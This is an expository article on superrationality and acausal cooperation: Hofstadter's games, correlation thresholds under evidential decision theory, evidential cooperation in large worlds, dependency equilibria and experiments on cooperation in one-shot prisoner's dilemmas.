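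Under the proportional, all-others and everyone rules, no shared probability of leaving the thousand is better than certainty, so everyone should leave it. The majority rule is different when the organiser counts the choices, because the boxes fill even if some players take the thousand. With 101 players, the best shared probability of leaving it is about 70%. The chance that the boxes stay empty is then about 1 in 100,000, and each player expects about $290 more than if everyone left the thousand. This 70% is higher than the 64.5% at which no player could gain by changing her strategy alone, so a player who thought only about her own effect on the count would take the thousand.

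Shared probabilities can also matter with two players. Sasidevan and Sinha call the best shared strategy in a symmetric game its "co-action equilibrium". If the sucker's payoff S is zero, they find that both players should always cooperate as long as the temptation T is no more than twice the reward R. Above that level, they do better by defecting some of the time, because a player who is equally likely to get T or nothing gets more on average than one who always gets R. In the letter game, T was $5 and R was $3, so certain cooperation was best. If T had been $10, two players would have done best to cooperate with probability 2/3, for an expected $3.67 each instead of $3. Hofstadter had already considered dice for both the Platonia dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma, although Sasidevan and Sinha present their approach as a departure from his.

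Hofstadter also ran a real game of this type, the Luring Lottery. Anyone could enter, as many times as they liked, by writing a number on a postcard, and more entries meant a better chance of winning. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Hofstadter guessed that about 10,000 people had read his column carefully enough to think about the problem. The best shared plan for that many people was for each of them to enter once with a probability of 1 in 6,667, which would have made the expected prize nearly $520,000.

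More than 2,000 people sent postcards. Of these, 1,133 asked for a single entry, which would have cut the prize to $883 even if nobody else had entered. But 33 people asked for a million entries, nine asked for a googol (a 1 followed by 100 zeros), and fourteen asked for a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros). Others defined numbers so huge that Hofstadter couldn't tell which was the largest. He never found out who had won, but the prize was practically zero. He had expected this, which was one reason he was sure the lottery posed no risk to the magazine. The entrants were strangers with no reason to think one another superrational, so the lottery, like the letter game, mainly shows how hard it is to meet the argument's conditions.

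### Does agreement favour cooperation?

Now suppose the players do meet the conditions and are certain to answer alike. A causal decision theorist can accept this, still think that taking the thousand is correct, and expect everyone else to take it too, since the players also answer alike if they all defect. Hofstadter himself said that the more convinced a player is of her answer, whatever it is, the surer she should be that the others share it.

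To conclude that she should cooperate, a player has to compare the two uniform outcomes as if she were choosing between them. According to Sasidevan and Sinha, the game theorist Ken Binmore objects to this comparison. The uniform outcomes lie on the diagonal of the payoff table, and players who consider only the diagonal are in effect making one decision as a group, whereas under the rules each player decides separately.

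Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, makes a related objection. His two prisoners, Andrea and Bryan, get one year each if both stay silent, and a prisoner who confesses while the other stays silent goes free. Once Andrea has concluded that both of them will stay silent, she can see that confessing would save her a year. Collins thinks staying silent is therefore not rational, because a rational decision must be stable against this kind of second thought.

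A superrational player could answer that Bryan will have the same second thought, so Andrea can't expect to be the only one who confesses. This is a good reason for her not to count on going free, but it doesn't show that confessing would make her worse off, because whatever Bryan in fact does, she gets a shorter sentence by confessing. Both sides can agree that the prisoners will make the same choice and that neither influences the other. They disagree about what Andrea should hold fixed when she imagines changing her mind, which is also what divides causal decision theory from its rivals.

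The comparison with arithmetic doesn't settle this. The girl can work out 507 divided by 13 without thinking about the boy, and only afterwards infer that he got the same result, but Hofstadter's players work out the answer from the fact that they will agree. Hofstadter admitted that the reasoning was circular, but called it "a benign circle of logic".

Sasidevan and Sinha go further and claim that standard game theory is inconsistent, because it assumes that all players are equally rational and then imagines one of them changing strategy alone. This claim seems too strong. A game theorist can predict that two identical players will both defect, and test that prediction by asking what one would gain by switching alone, without believing that either ever would.

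Tohmé and Viglizzo's formal version shows where the extra assumption comes in. They call an act "superrationally justifiable" if everyone choosing it gives each player at least as high a payoff as everyone choosing any other act, and they prove that every symmetric game has at least one such act. They then describe a player who is certain that all the others share her beliefs and will choose a particular justifiable act. These beliefs are not enough to make her cooperate, because even if she is certain that the other player will cooperate, she would get a higher payoff by defecting. So they add a rule, which a causal decision theorist would reject, that she chooses whatever she expects the others to choose. With this rule, they can prove that if there is only one justifiable act, everyone chooses it.

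There are two main ways to defend the rule. An evidential decision theorist would say that a player's own choice is evidence of what the others will choose. The computer scientist Ghislain Fourny prefers a counterfactual claim. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), he reads Hofstadter as saying that if one player had chosen differently, all the others would have made that different choice too. On this reading, the players' choices can depend on one another even though none causes the others.

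The best uniform outcome at least passes a weaker test. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, proves that it never pays a player less than she could have guaranteed herself. Her worst possible payoff from any act is no higher than her payoff when everyone chooses that act, and the best uniform outcome pays at least that much. But she can count on this payoff only if the others choose the same act, since a player who leaves the thousand while everyone else takes it gets nothing.

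### Several equally good answers

Hofstadter's argument also requires the best answer to be unique. Tohmé and Viglizzo give an example in which two players each choose a, b or c. They get 3 each if both choose a or both choose b, 2 each if both choose c, and nothing if they choose differently. Both a and b are superrationally justifiable, so two superrational players could choose different ones and get nothing. Sasidevan and Sinha claim that their co-action equilibrium is always unique, but the same game with only a and b is a counterexample.

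If each player tosses a coin to choose between a and b, they match half the time and expect 1.5 each. They can do better with c. If nothing distinguishes a from b, c is the only act they can single out by reasoning, and two players who realise this can both choose it and be sure of getting 2 each.

In another of Tohmé and Viglizzo's examples, two players get 1 each if they choose different acts and nothing if they choose the same one. If both use the same strategy, the best they can do is each toss a coin, for an expected payoff of one half. The game's two ordinary equilibria, in which they choose different acts, would give each of them 1, but players who can't communicate have no way to decide who does what.

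Standard game theory also has trouble explaining how players choose between equilibria. Gold and Colman (2018) point out in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that it can't explain why players would select an outcome even when it is best for all of them. Under the everyone rule, for instance, the symmetry argument selects the better of the two equilibria, and nobody has to pass up a gain to reach it.

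### Players and payoffs that differ

Real players are rarely all alike. Sasidevan and Sinha suggest sorting them into groups whose members regard one another as identical. Each member assumes that the rest of her group will use the same strategy as she does, and takes the strategies of the other groups as given. Whether a group gains by cooperating depends on the payoff rule and the group's size. A player in a group of one is playing the ordinary game, and the symmetry argument gives her no reason to cooperate.

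The payoffs can differ too. Suppose that in Lewis's game Alice can take a sure $1,000 and may get a million, while Sue can take a sure $2,000 and may get only half a million:

| | Sue leaves her $2,000 | Sue takes her $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice leaves her $1,000** | Alice $1,000,000, Sue $500,000 | Alice $0, Sue $502,000 |
| **Alice takes her $1,000** | Alice $1,001,000, Sue $0 | Alice $1,000, Sue $2,000 |

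The two women now face different problems, so symmetry no longer implies that they will give the same answer. Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* replaces symmetry with the assumptions that each player is rational and correctly predicts the outcome, and that both would still be true if the outcome had been different. Fourny then crosses out, round by round, every outcome that is incompatible with these assumptions.

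In the first round, Alice can guarantee herself $1,000 by taking it, so she would never knowingly end up with nothing. Sue can guarantee herself $2,000, so she wouldn't either. This eliminates the two outcomes in which only one of them leaves her money. In the second round, the only remaining outcome in which Alice leaves her $1,000 pays her $1,000,000, so if she foresaw that both of them would take the money, she would rather leave hers. This eliminates the outcome in which both take the money, and only the one in which both leave it remains. Fourny calls an outcome that survives every round a Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium.

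This method can recommend a strictly dominated act. In one of Fourny's examples, each player has three options and the only Nash equilibrium pays them 5 and 6. His method selects an outcome that pays 6 and 8, although the player who gets 6 could get 7 by switching alone to an act that is better for her whatever the other does. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014) apply the same assumptions to games in which players move in turn. They see the result as the counterpart of superrationality for those games, and link it to the reasoning of people who leave the thousand in Newcomb's problem.

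A causal decision theorist would object to the second round. Given that Sue takes her $2,000, Alice would get nothing by leaving her $1,000. Fourny's method assumes that Sue would have foreseen this change and chosen differently. So the method shows that cooperation doesn't require symmetry, but it still depends on the link between choices that the causal decision theorist rejects.

The method also has trouble with larger groups. It requires that no player is indifferent between two outcomes, but under the proportional rule with three players, each player is indifferent about which of the other two leaves the thousand. Fourny suggests removing such ties by changing the payoffs very slightly, but even then no outcome survives. The first two rounds eliminate every outcome in which fewer than two players leave the thousand. After that, a player can take the thousand only in an outcome where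 both of the others leave theirs, so taking it seems to guarantee her about $1,001,000. All three players can reason this way, and no outcome pays them all that much.

Fourny found that the game of chicken has no Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, for a similar reason. He also argued that public goods games of any size lead to full cooperation, but his method selects no outcome in a three-player version where each player contributes everything or nothing and the pot doubles. In the boxes games with three players, his method selects universal cooperation under the all-others and everyone rules, but it selects no outcome under the proportional rule or when the organiser counts a majority. Hofstadter's simpler argument gives an answer in all four cases because it only covers outcomes in which identical players follow the same strategy.

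## How much correlation is enough

Hofstadter's players are certain to give the same answer. Two ordinary people in Lewis's game cannot be sure they will choose alike, but each may still treat her own choice as some evidence about the other's. An evidential decision theorist can calculate how strong this evidence must be before she should leave the thousand. The required strength depends on the payoff rule, and in Lewis's game very weak evidence is enough.

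### The threshold for two players

Suppose Alice thinks that Sue will leave her thousand with probability a if Alice leaves hers, and with probability b if Alice takes hers. Under EDT, Alice's expected payoffs are:

- a × $1,000,000 for leaving the thousand
- b × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for taking it

Leaving the small prize is better for Alice when the correlation gap, a − b, is greater than 0.001. Here a is the probability that the other player cooperates given that Alice cooperates, and b is the probability that the other player cooperates given that Alice defects. For other sums of money, the gap has to be greater than r, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

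Lewis expressed the same threshold as a level of reliability. Sue's choice matches Alice's with probability a if Alice leaves the thousand, and with probability 1 − b if Alice takes it. The average of these is (1 + a − b)/2, so a − b exceeds r exactly when the average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2. With these prizes the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. Lewis added that r may be somewhat higher than the ratio of the sums, because extra money is worth less to someone who already has a lot. If the million is worth only a hundred times as much to Alice as the thousand, the threshold rises to 0.505.

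Since only the difference between a and b matters, Alice can have a reason to cooperate with someone who will probably defect. If Sue has a 5.2% chance of leaving her thousand when Alice leaves hers and a 5% chance when Alice takes hers, Alice's expected payoff is $52,000 for leaving it and $51,000 for taking it, even though she will most likely get nothing if she leaves it.

A small gap can also come from a slim chance of a perfect match. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that Sue will decide exactly as she does, and that otherwise their choices are unrelated. The gap is then 0.002, twice what she needs.

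In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), the philosopher John Leslie argued that imperfect copies matter in much the same way as perfect ones. He imagined playing a prisoner's dilemma against a computer model of himself, with a thousand or a million minutes out of prison at stake. If voltage irregularities made the model go wrong 8% of the time, he thought it would be foolish to confess in the hope that it would go wrong. He also thought it didn't matter whether the errors came from a poor power supply or a crude model.

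The threshold is this low only because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If the small prize were half the size of the large one, the gap would have to be more than 0.5 and the average reliability more than 75%.

### Larger groups

Under the proportional rule, each other player who leaves the thousand adds $1,000,000/(n − 1) to Alice's box. Her choice changes the expected number of other cooperators by the sum of her correlation gaps with all n − 1 of them. She should therefore leave the thousand if

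(sum of the gaps) × $1,000,000/(n − 1) > $1,000,

which means that the average gap must be greater than 0.001. This is the two-player threshold again, and it is the same for any number of players. The calculation doesn't assume that the other players choose independently of one another, because expected values add up either way.

The gaps don't have to be equal. If one of 100 other players is an exact copy of Alice and the other 99 are unrelated to her, the average gap is 0.01, ten times what she needs. A single copy is enough with fewer than 1,000 other players. In a game with 8 billion people, she would need about 8 million copies, or a very slight correlation with nearly everyone.

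The all-others rule is much more demanding, because one mismatch empties the box. Suppose that each of N others matches Alice's choice with probability p, whichever choice she makes, and that their errors are independent given her choice. The box is full with probability p^N if she leaves the thousand and (1 − p)^N if she takes it, so she should leave it if

p^N − (1 − p)^N > 0.001.

The table shows the largest number of others for which this holds.

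| Reliability of each other player | All-others rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| **51%** | 8 | Any number |
| **60%** | 13 | Any number |
| **90%** | 65 | Any number |
| **99%** | 687 | Any number |
| **99.9%** | 6,904 | Any number |

Independent errors are the main problem here. The others might instead always agree with one another, perhaps because they all find the same argument convincing. If they then match Alice 99% of the time, the gap is 0.98 however many of them there are. So under the all-others rule, Alice needs to know how the others' choices are correlated with one another as well as how each is correlated with hers.

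### Groups in which only some players match

In Hofstadter's letter game, a player could reasonably think that some of the other nineteen reasoned as she did and that the rest didn't. Suppose k of them will choose whatever she chooses, and each of the remaining m cooperates with probability q whatever she does. With Hofstadter's payoffs for each pair of players ($3 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection, and $5 and nothing if only one defects), her expected winnings in dollars are:

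- 3k + 3mq if she cooperates
- k + 5mq + m(1 − q) if she defects

In Hofstadter's 20-player prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by cooperating when 2k > m(1 + q), where k is the number of other players who will make the same choice she does, m is the number of remaining players, and q is the fraction of those remaining players who cooperate. She needs 7 matching players if none of the rest would cooperate, and 10 if all of them would. Hofstadter's friends cooperated at a rate of 30%, and at that rate she needs 8.

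She needs more matching players when the rest are more cooperative, because defecting gains her $2 against a cooperator but only $1 against a defector. In the boxes games, the thousand is worth the same whatever the others do, so the behaviour of unrelated players does not affect the calculation.

If all nineteen are instead imperfect matches, equally reliable whether she cooperates or defects, each has to match her more than 5/7 of the time (about 71%). More generally, the average gap in this game has to be more than a third, which is hundreds of times the threshold in Lewis's game. None of the cooperators' replies that Hofstadter printed used the symmetry argument, so a player who cooperated because of it probably had far fewer than seven matches. Even an evidential decision theorist should have defected if she had known this.

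*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) uses a simpler version with twenty players. A cooperator gives each of the others $2, and a defector gets $5 for herself, whatever the others do. A player does better by cooperating if at least three others will make the same choice as she does, because together they would give her at least $6.

### Cooperation with distant strangers

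People usually know something about how others behave already, so their own choices give them little further evidence about it. Oesterheld therefore thinks that superrationality has few implications for how people on Earth deal with each other. His paper is about beings too far away for us to observe. He argues that the universe is probably so large that it contains vast numbers of intelligent beings, and that some of them think about such problems the way we do. Researchers now call cooperation with them evidential cooperation in large worlds.

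Each cooperator promotes the others' goals in her own part of the universe, without sending them anything. This benefits the others only if they care about what happens there. In Oesterheld's example, one person cares only about reducing suffering but lives in a place where little suffering is left. She can do 1 unit of good by her own standards, or 100 units by the standards of people who value things such as art and science. Elsewhere, someone who cares about art lives in a world that is already full of interesting things but where suffering would be easy to relieve. Both would prefer that each work for the other's goal, although neither can affect what the other does.

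Our correlation with any one stranger is likely to be very weak, but Oesterheld argues that the large number of strangers makes up for this. He supposes that 99.99% of them have no correlation with us. If the remaining 0.01% number a billion, and our cooperating raises the chance that each of them cooperates by one percentage point, we should expect ten million more cooperators. We would also be helping many free riders, but they would act the same way whether or not we cooperated.

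Negative correlations could cancel some of this effect. Oesterheld doubts that they are common, because learning that a randomly chosen being had cooperated should make us expect more cooperation from the rest. They are also limited mathematically, since even three players cannot all be opposites of one another. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same.

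Large numbers are not enough by themselves, however. The proportional rule already shows this, since adding players also shrinks what each of them contributes. In an idealised calculation, Oesterheld considers n players who are certain to choose alike. Each can produce an amount b<sub>u</sub> of value for herself, or an amount b<sub>other</sub> for each of k others chosen at random. If everyone helps others, each player can expect help from k of them, so helping is better when

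k × b<sub>other</sub> > b<sub>u</sub>.

The expected benefit no longer depends on the number of players. If the correlation gap is only g, the benefit shrinks to roughly g × k × b<sub>other</sub>, so a weak correlation is enough only if each act helps many others. In a large universe it may, because work on a goal benefits everyone who has that goal. But then a player's choice is also evidence about what people who share her goal will choose, and by cooperating they would give up some of their work on it.

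### Different aims and uncertain partners

Johannes Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, includes both effects in a formal model. Each player is a civilisation, and its type describes what it values and what it is able to do. Players know their own types but have only probabilities for everyone else's. If the benefits from different players simply add up, the expected utility of a player of type t is

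u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t),

where u(t′, t) is what a player of type t′ produces for one of type t, p(t′ | t) is the probability that any other player is of type t′, and the sum runs over all types.

When n is very large, the first term hardly matters, so a player can ignore her own sacrifice, but not the sacrifices that others of her type make along with her, because those grow with n as fast as the benefits do. A compromise is worthwhile for her if her gains from the other types, weighted by their probability, exceed what her own type gives up, weighted in the same way.

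One of Treutlein's examples has two equally likely types of player. A player can cooperate, producing 2 units for each type, or defect, producing 3 units for her own type and nothing for the other. Suppose it is certain that either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. With only one other player, cooperating is worth 4 units to her on average and defecting 4.5, because half the time the other player is of her own type and there is nothing to trade. With ten others, cooperating is worth 22 and defecting 18. Cooperation is better with three or more others, because the average gain of half a unit from each of them then adds up to more than the 1 unit she gives up.

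More players would not help if she thought most of them shared her aims. In a very large group with these payoffs, cooperating is better only if each other player has more than a one-in-three chance of being the opposite type from her. If everyone is certain to be the same type, no trade is possible.

When players can divide their resources as they like, the gains from trade shrink even faster as a different type becomes less likely. Treutlein considers a case in which the value each goal gets from resources rises with their square root. If the two types are equally likely, each player splits her resources evenly and both types do about 41% better than without the trade. If each player thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that another player is of the other type, the best symmetric plan gives the other type's goal a tenth of the resources, and the gain falls to about 5%. The gain falls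 because there are fewer partners and each contributes less. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall more slowly.

Treutlein models doubts about whether other players reason in the same way by splitting each type into two: players who cooperate for evidential reasons, and players whose choices are unrelated to those of the first group. Such doubts then lower the probability of meeting a useful partner.

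If a player's choice is equally weak evidence about people who share her aims and people who don't, the gains and losses from compromising both shrink, and with enough players the compromise is still worthwhile. But if her choice is strong evidence only about people who share her aims, she should expect the losses without the gains. Oesterheld is sceptical of the worry that people correlate only with near copies of themselves, who would mostly want the same things, because the same way of making decisions can serve very different aims. He also admits that there is no agreed method for working out such correlations, which makes this one of the weakest points in the case for cooperating with distant strangers.

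Differing aims also make it unclear what cooperating would consist of. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players who can send one another cake but cannot talk:

| | Has | Prefers |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | Vanilla, twice as much |
| **Player 2** | 3 vanilla | Strawberry, four times as much |
| **Player 3** | 1 strawberry | Neither |

There are infinitely many ways they could all do better by exchanging cakes, and the players can't tell from the problem which one the others have in mind. Oesterheld proposes that everyone should maximise the same weighted sum of all the players' utilities. Treutlein agrees that they must all maximise the same sum to achieve all the possible gains, but shows that some standard ways of setting the weights can leave a player worse off than with no compromise. He suggests that players might settle on the Nash bargaining solution,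 which maximises the product of everyone's gains. Even then, a smaller group can sometimes do better by compromising only among themselves.

### Beliefs that hold together

All these calculations take the correlation gap as given. But each player is forming beliefs about people who are forming beliefs about her, and game theorists want to know which sets of beliefs are consistent. In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a test based on conditional expected utility, which EDT maximises.

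Spohn starts from a joint probability distribution, which gives a probability to each combination of choices. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act to which it gives a positive probability has at least as high an expected payoff, conditional on the player choosing it, as any of her other acts would have conditional on her choosing them. The players' choices can depend on each other in any way, whereas in a Nash equilibrium they have to be independent. Spohn interprets the probabilities as beliefs about what the players will do, since nobody in these games chooses at random.

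The definition has a technical problem with acts of zero probability, because a payoff conditional on something that never happens can't be calculated in the ordinary way. Spohn deals with this by using a sequence of distributions in which every act has positive probability. In Lewis's game, for example, suppose Alice and Sue both leave the thousand with probability 1 − ε and both take it with probability ε. Given that Alice leaves it, she gets $1,000,000, and given that she takes it, she gets $1,000. This remains true as ε shrinks to zero, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. So is every Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection.

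In an equilibrium where both acts have positive probability, a player must expect the same payoff from each, or she would never choose the worse one. In Lewis's game, this means that the correlation gap is exactly r. In Spohn's prisoner's dilemma, the small prize is half the large one, so the gap is exactly one half in every such equilibrium.

Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium had already given game theorists another way to allow for dependence between players' acts. A mediator picks a combination of acts at random and privately tells each player her part, and nobody can gain by doing something else. But each player still makes the causal comparison, assuming that the others will keep to their parts if she departs from hers. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

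Unlike Hofstadter's argument, Spohn's test doesn't need symmetry. In a later paper, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus extend the idea to any finite number of players. They prove that any outcome at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. So in the game where Alice can take $1,000 and Sue can take $2,000, both can rationally leave the money, since each then gets far more than if both take it. Treutlein proves a similar result for players who are unsure of one another's aims.

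The same theorem also allows many outcomes other than everyone cooperating. Under the proportional rule with three players, for example, suppose two leave the thousand and the third takes it. The two get $500,000 each and the third gets $1,001,000. All three do better than if everyone had taken the thousand, so this is also a dependency equilibrium. The third player needs no special beliefs to take the thousand, since leaving it could never bring her more than $1,000,000. But each of the other two would get $501,000 by taking the thousand if nobody else's choice changed, so each must believe that taking it would indicate at least slightly less cooperation from the others.

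Spohn and colleagues also give an example in which two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if they choose differently. If each is certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does, each expects nothing from either choice, so these beliefs give neither player a reason to change her choice. The only general lower limit Spohn and colleagues find on a player's expected payoff is the amount she could have guaranteed herself, which is $1,000 in Lewis's game.

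Games usually have far more dependency equilibria than Nash equilibria. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Sturmfels, 2022) describes the equations that define dependency equilibria for any number of players. According to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), a typical game has only isolated Nash equilibria, while its dependency equilibria form a set of many dimensions. That paper studies an intermediate concept in which a network specifies which players' choices may depend on each other, so a modeller could rule out links that make no sense.

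Dependency equilibria therefore show that two cooperators can have consistent beliefs and both maximise conditional expected utility, but not that a player ought to have those beliefs. Spohn and colleagues point out that rational players would have to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they never chose one equilibrium when another was better for everyone, but leave the choice between equilibria open.

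### The causal theorist's reply

A causal decision theorist can accept every threshold in this section as correct arithmetic and still take the thousand. Lewis held that two ideas of rationality begin to disagree when average reliability rises above 0.5005. He called the game a "non-problem" below that point, because both ideas favour taking the thousand. He still favoured taking the thousand at higher reliabilities, because Alice has no influence on Sue however large the correlation gap is.

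Leslie replied that the dominance argument wrongly treats the two choices as disconnected. In his example, the other player is an actor who tries to copy Leslie's movements and sometimes fails. A table of the four outcomes would still show confessing as better in every case, but staying silent would obviously be wiser. He thought this remained true even if the actor made mistakes 49% of the time. The example shows that the table alone isn't enough to decide what to do. But a causal decision theorist would agree with Leslie about the actor, because one player's movement causes the other's.

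Leslie needed a connection that is as good as causation without being causation, which he called "quasi-causation". He introduced it with a perfectly symmetrical, deterministic universe in which his double on the far side does whatever he does. If Leslie were to throw a stone, his double would throw one too, though neither throw causes the other. Such a claim about what the other would do is hard to deny in that universe, but much less clear for two people who merely tend to agree. If Alice and Sue make the same choice 60% of the time because they had the same teachers, it doesn't follow that Sue would have chosen differently if Alice had. EDT requires only the statistical link, so it can handle weak correlations more easily than a theory that relies on what the other player would have done.

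Another causal argument is that if neither choice influences the other, neither can be evidence about the other, so there should be no gap. Spohn and colleagues call this inference a fallacy. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that two events can be correlated either because one causes the other or because something else causes both. The robbers in the original prisoner's dilemma might have committed crimes together for years, and each might have partly shaped the other's way of thinking. Their choices could then be correlated without either choice affecting the other. This doesn't answer Lewis, though, since he never denied that the players' choices could be correlated.

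### Knowing one's own reasons

Even an evidential decision theorist may find that the gap disappears when she examines her own thinking. Scott Buresh did something like this in the letter game. He had already learned about the others from his inclination to cooperate, so his final choice seemed to give him no further evidence about them.

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed a general version of this argument, which Spohn (2003) discusses in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*. Suppose that whatever makes a player and her predictor agree affects her choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what her beliefs and desires are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. Then the chance of a full box is the same whatever she does, so she should take the thousand even under EDT.

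Oesterheld uses similar reasoning to defend EDT in cases like that of Nozick's son. In his example, a gene makes people want to chew gum and also causes throat abscesses, although chewing gum protects against them. Someone who gives up gum because she has read about the gene and applied EDT has learned little about whether she has it. Her reasoning already explains her choice, just as a sprinkler can explain a wet lawn without rain. A defender of acausal cooperation therefore has to explain why knowing one's own reasoning breaks the correlation with a gene but not with another player.

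Oesterheld argues that another player, unlike a gene, can reason and may be weighing the same argument. If Alice leaves the thousand because the symmetry argument convinces her, she learns something about everyone else who is considering it. She can know her own beliefs and desires beforehand without knowing what she will conclude, just as she can know which sum two calculators have to do without knowing the answer. This reply is good while she is still making up her mind, but weaker if she can already predict her conclusion, because she would then learn as much about Sue from the prediction as from the choice itself.

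The reply also limits which players she can expect to cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who tries to conclude that everyone should cooperate unless their name is Dennis. The other players have no reason to favour Dennis, so he learns only that each of them may be tempted to make an exception for herself. Similarly, a player who cooperates because of superrationality learns nothing from this about people who think superrationality is silly.

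Spohn defended taking both boxes for more than twenty years before he came to think that taking one could be rational, even on causal grounds. Eells assumes that the player makes her decision in front of the boxes, but Spohn suggests that she can regard herself as carrying out a decision she made long before. If the predictor based the forecast on that earlier decision, then the decision caused both the forecast and the act, and the player's knowing about it doesn't make it irrelevant. In the prisoner's dilemma, he imagines two decisions that take shape over time and influence each other.

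This answer fits players who have dealt with each other before better than it fits strangers, because it requires some earlier contact through which each player's decision could affect the other's. Spohn acknowledges that this seems to violate the independence that defines the prisoner's dilemma. As Treutlein notes, distant civilisations have had no such contact, so any correlation with them must come from similar reasoning.

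Knowledge about the other players can remove the correlation too. In another of Oesterheld's stories, a player is about to post a reply to one of Hofstadter's games when a postal worker, whose predictions are almost always right, says that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice no longer gives her much evidence about theirs, so EDT now favours defecting. But the postal worker tells every player something similar, which is one reason so many of them defect. Oesterheld thinks the players should act as they would have committed to act before hearing the prediction, which is the idea behind updateless decision theory. Players who do this can keep cooperating, but they have to ignore evidence that they would use under ordinary EDT.

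The payoff rule also affects how much self-knowledge weakens the case for cooperating. Suppose that Alice starts with a correlation gap of 0.5 and that examining her own motives removes 99% of it. The remaining 0.005 is five times what she needs to justify cooperating in Lewis's game or under the proportional rule. In Hofstadter's letter game, the gap has to be more than a third, so she should defect.

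## Experiments on whether players reason this way

The correlation gap matters in practice only if people's choices are evidence about one another's and people use this evidence when they choose. In most of the relevant experiments, strangers play a prisoner's dilemma once, without meeting, and many of the players cooperate. *Evidential Equilibria* (Al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2015) reports that about half cooperate when the choices have neutral labels, and up to 60% when the instructions use friendlier words, such as "cooperative game". One experiment found that 37% of students and 56% of prison inmates cooperated.

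At least three things could explain this. A player may use evidential reasoning, treating her own choice as evidence about the other player's and cooperating because she then expects to earn more. She may instead lean towards cooperating for some unrelated reason and assume that other people lean the same way, which psychologists call projection. Or she may be generous and want the other player to do well.

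### Are strangers' choices correlated?

When an experimenter pairs strangers at random, nothing links the two members of a particular pair. But a player who doesn't know how common cooperation is can still learn something about the other player from her own choice, because they come from the same population. Suppose she starts by thinking that every rate of cooperation from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the only choice she has seen is her own, she should then expect a cooperation rate of two-thirds if she cooperated and one-third if she defected, which gives her a correlation gap of one-third.

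Real players' expectations are close to these figures. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami report that both cooperators and defectors think others will make the same choice as them with a probability of 0.6 to 0.7.

A gap of one-third is more than 300 times the threshold in Lewis's game, but it is too small for Hofstadter's letter game, where a player with these expectations would earn an average of about $2.33 from each opponent by defecting and $2 by cooperating. The gap shrinks to 1/(n + 3) after the player has seen n other people choose. When n is 100, the gap is just under 1%, which is nearly ten times the threshold in Lewis's game but far below the threshold in most laboratory games, where a player gains a much larger share of what is at stake by defecting.

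Expectations could also shape choices, since someone who expects the other player to cooperate may cooperate because it seems fair. The game of hawk and dove helps separate the two possibilities. In Al-Nowaihi and Dhami's version, two doves get 2 each, two hawks get nothing, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 3 and the dove gets 1. A selfish player who expects to meet a dove should therefore play hawk. Yet Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant found that the more likely people were to play dove, the more likely they thought the other player was to do the same. If these players were selfish, their own inclinations must have shaped their expectations.

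John Orbell and Robyn Dawes argued in the early 1990s that projection gives cooperators an advantage when people can refuse to play. Someone who means to cooperate expects others to cooperate too, so she is more willing to enter the game. They need to assume only projection, because her expectation affects her decision to enter but not her choice in the game.

Krueger (2008) writes that most people strongly expect members of their own groups to act as they do, but have no firm expectations about outsiders.

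### When players know what the other has done

The best-known evidence for evidential reasoning comes from Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), which compared how often people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when they knew the other player's choice and when they didn't. People cooperated in 3% of games when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

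This is hard to reconcile with Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, a rule of decision theory. Under this rule, a player who would defect after learning the other player's choice, whichever it was, should also defect without knowing it. The group's rate of cooperation under uncertainty should have been between 3% and 16%, depending on how many cooperators people expected to meet. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami list four later studies that replicated and extended the result.

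Evidential reasoning explains the pattern well. Once a player knows what the other has done, her own choice tells her nothing more about it, so the only consideration left is the extra money from defecting. Generosity is a poor explanation, since a generous person has at least as much reason to help someone who has just helped her. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami illustrate this with a game in which two cooperators get 8 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets nothing. A player who dislikes being ahead might subtract 0.3 for every unit by which she beats the other player. If she knows the other player has cooperated, defecting is worth 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7 to her, so she would rather cooperate and get 8. Learning that the other player had cooperated should make people like her cooperate more, but in the experiment cooperation fell.

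Shafir and Tversky call their players' behaviour "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice influenced the outcome without believing that it does, rather than concluding that the players were following evidential decision theory. Hammond (2008) quotes the passage in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. Tversky and Shafir's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* offers a simpler account: people who don't know what has happened are often reluctant to think through each possibility. Such a player might not notice that defecting pays more in both cases until someone tells her whether the other player cooperated or defected.

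Shafir and Tversky also gave people a Newcomb game in which a computer program predicted their choices, and most players declined the smaller, certain prize. Generosity can't explain this, because declining the prize benefits nobody else. But a reluctance to think through both possible predictions could explain it just as well as evidential reasoning.

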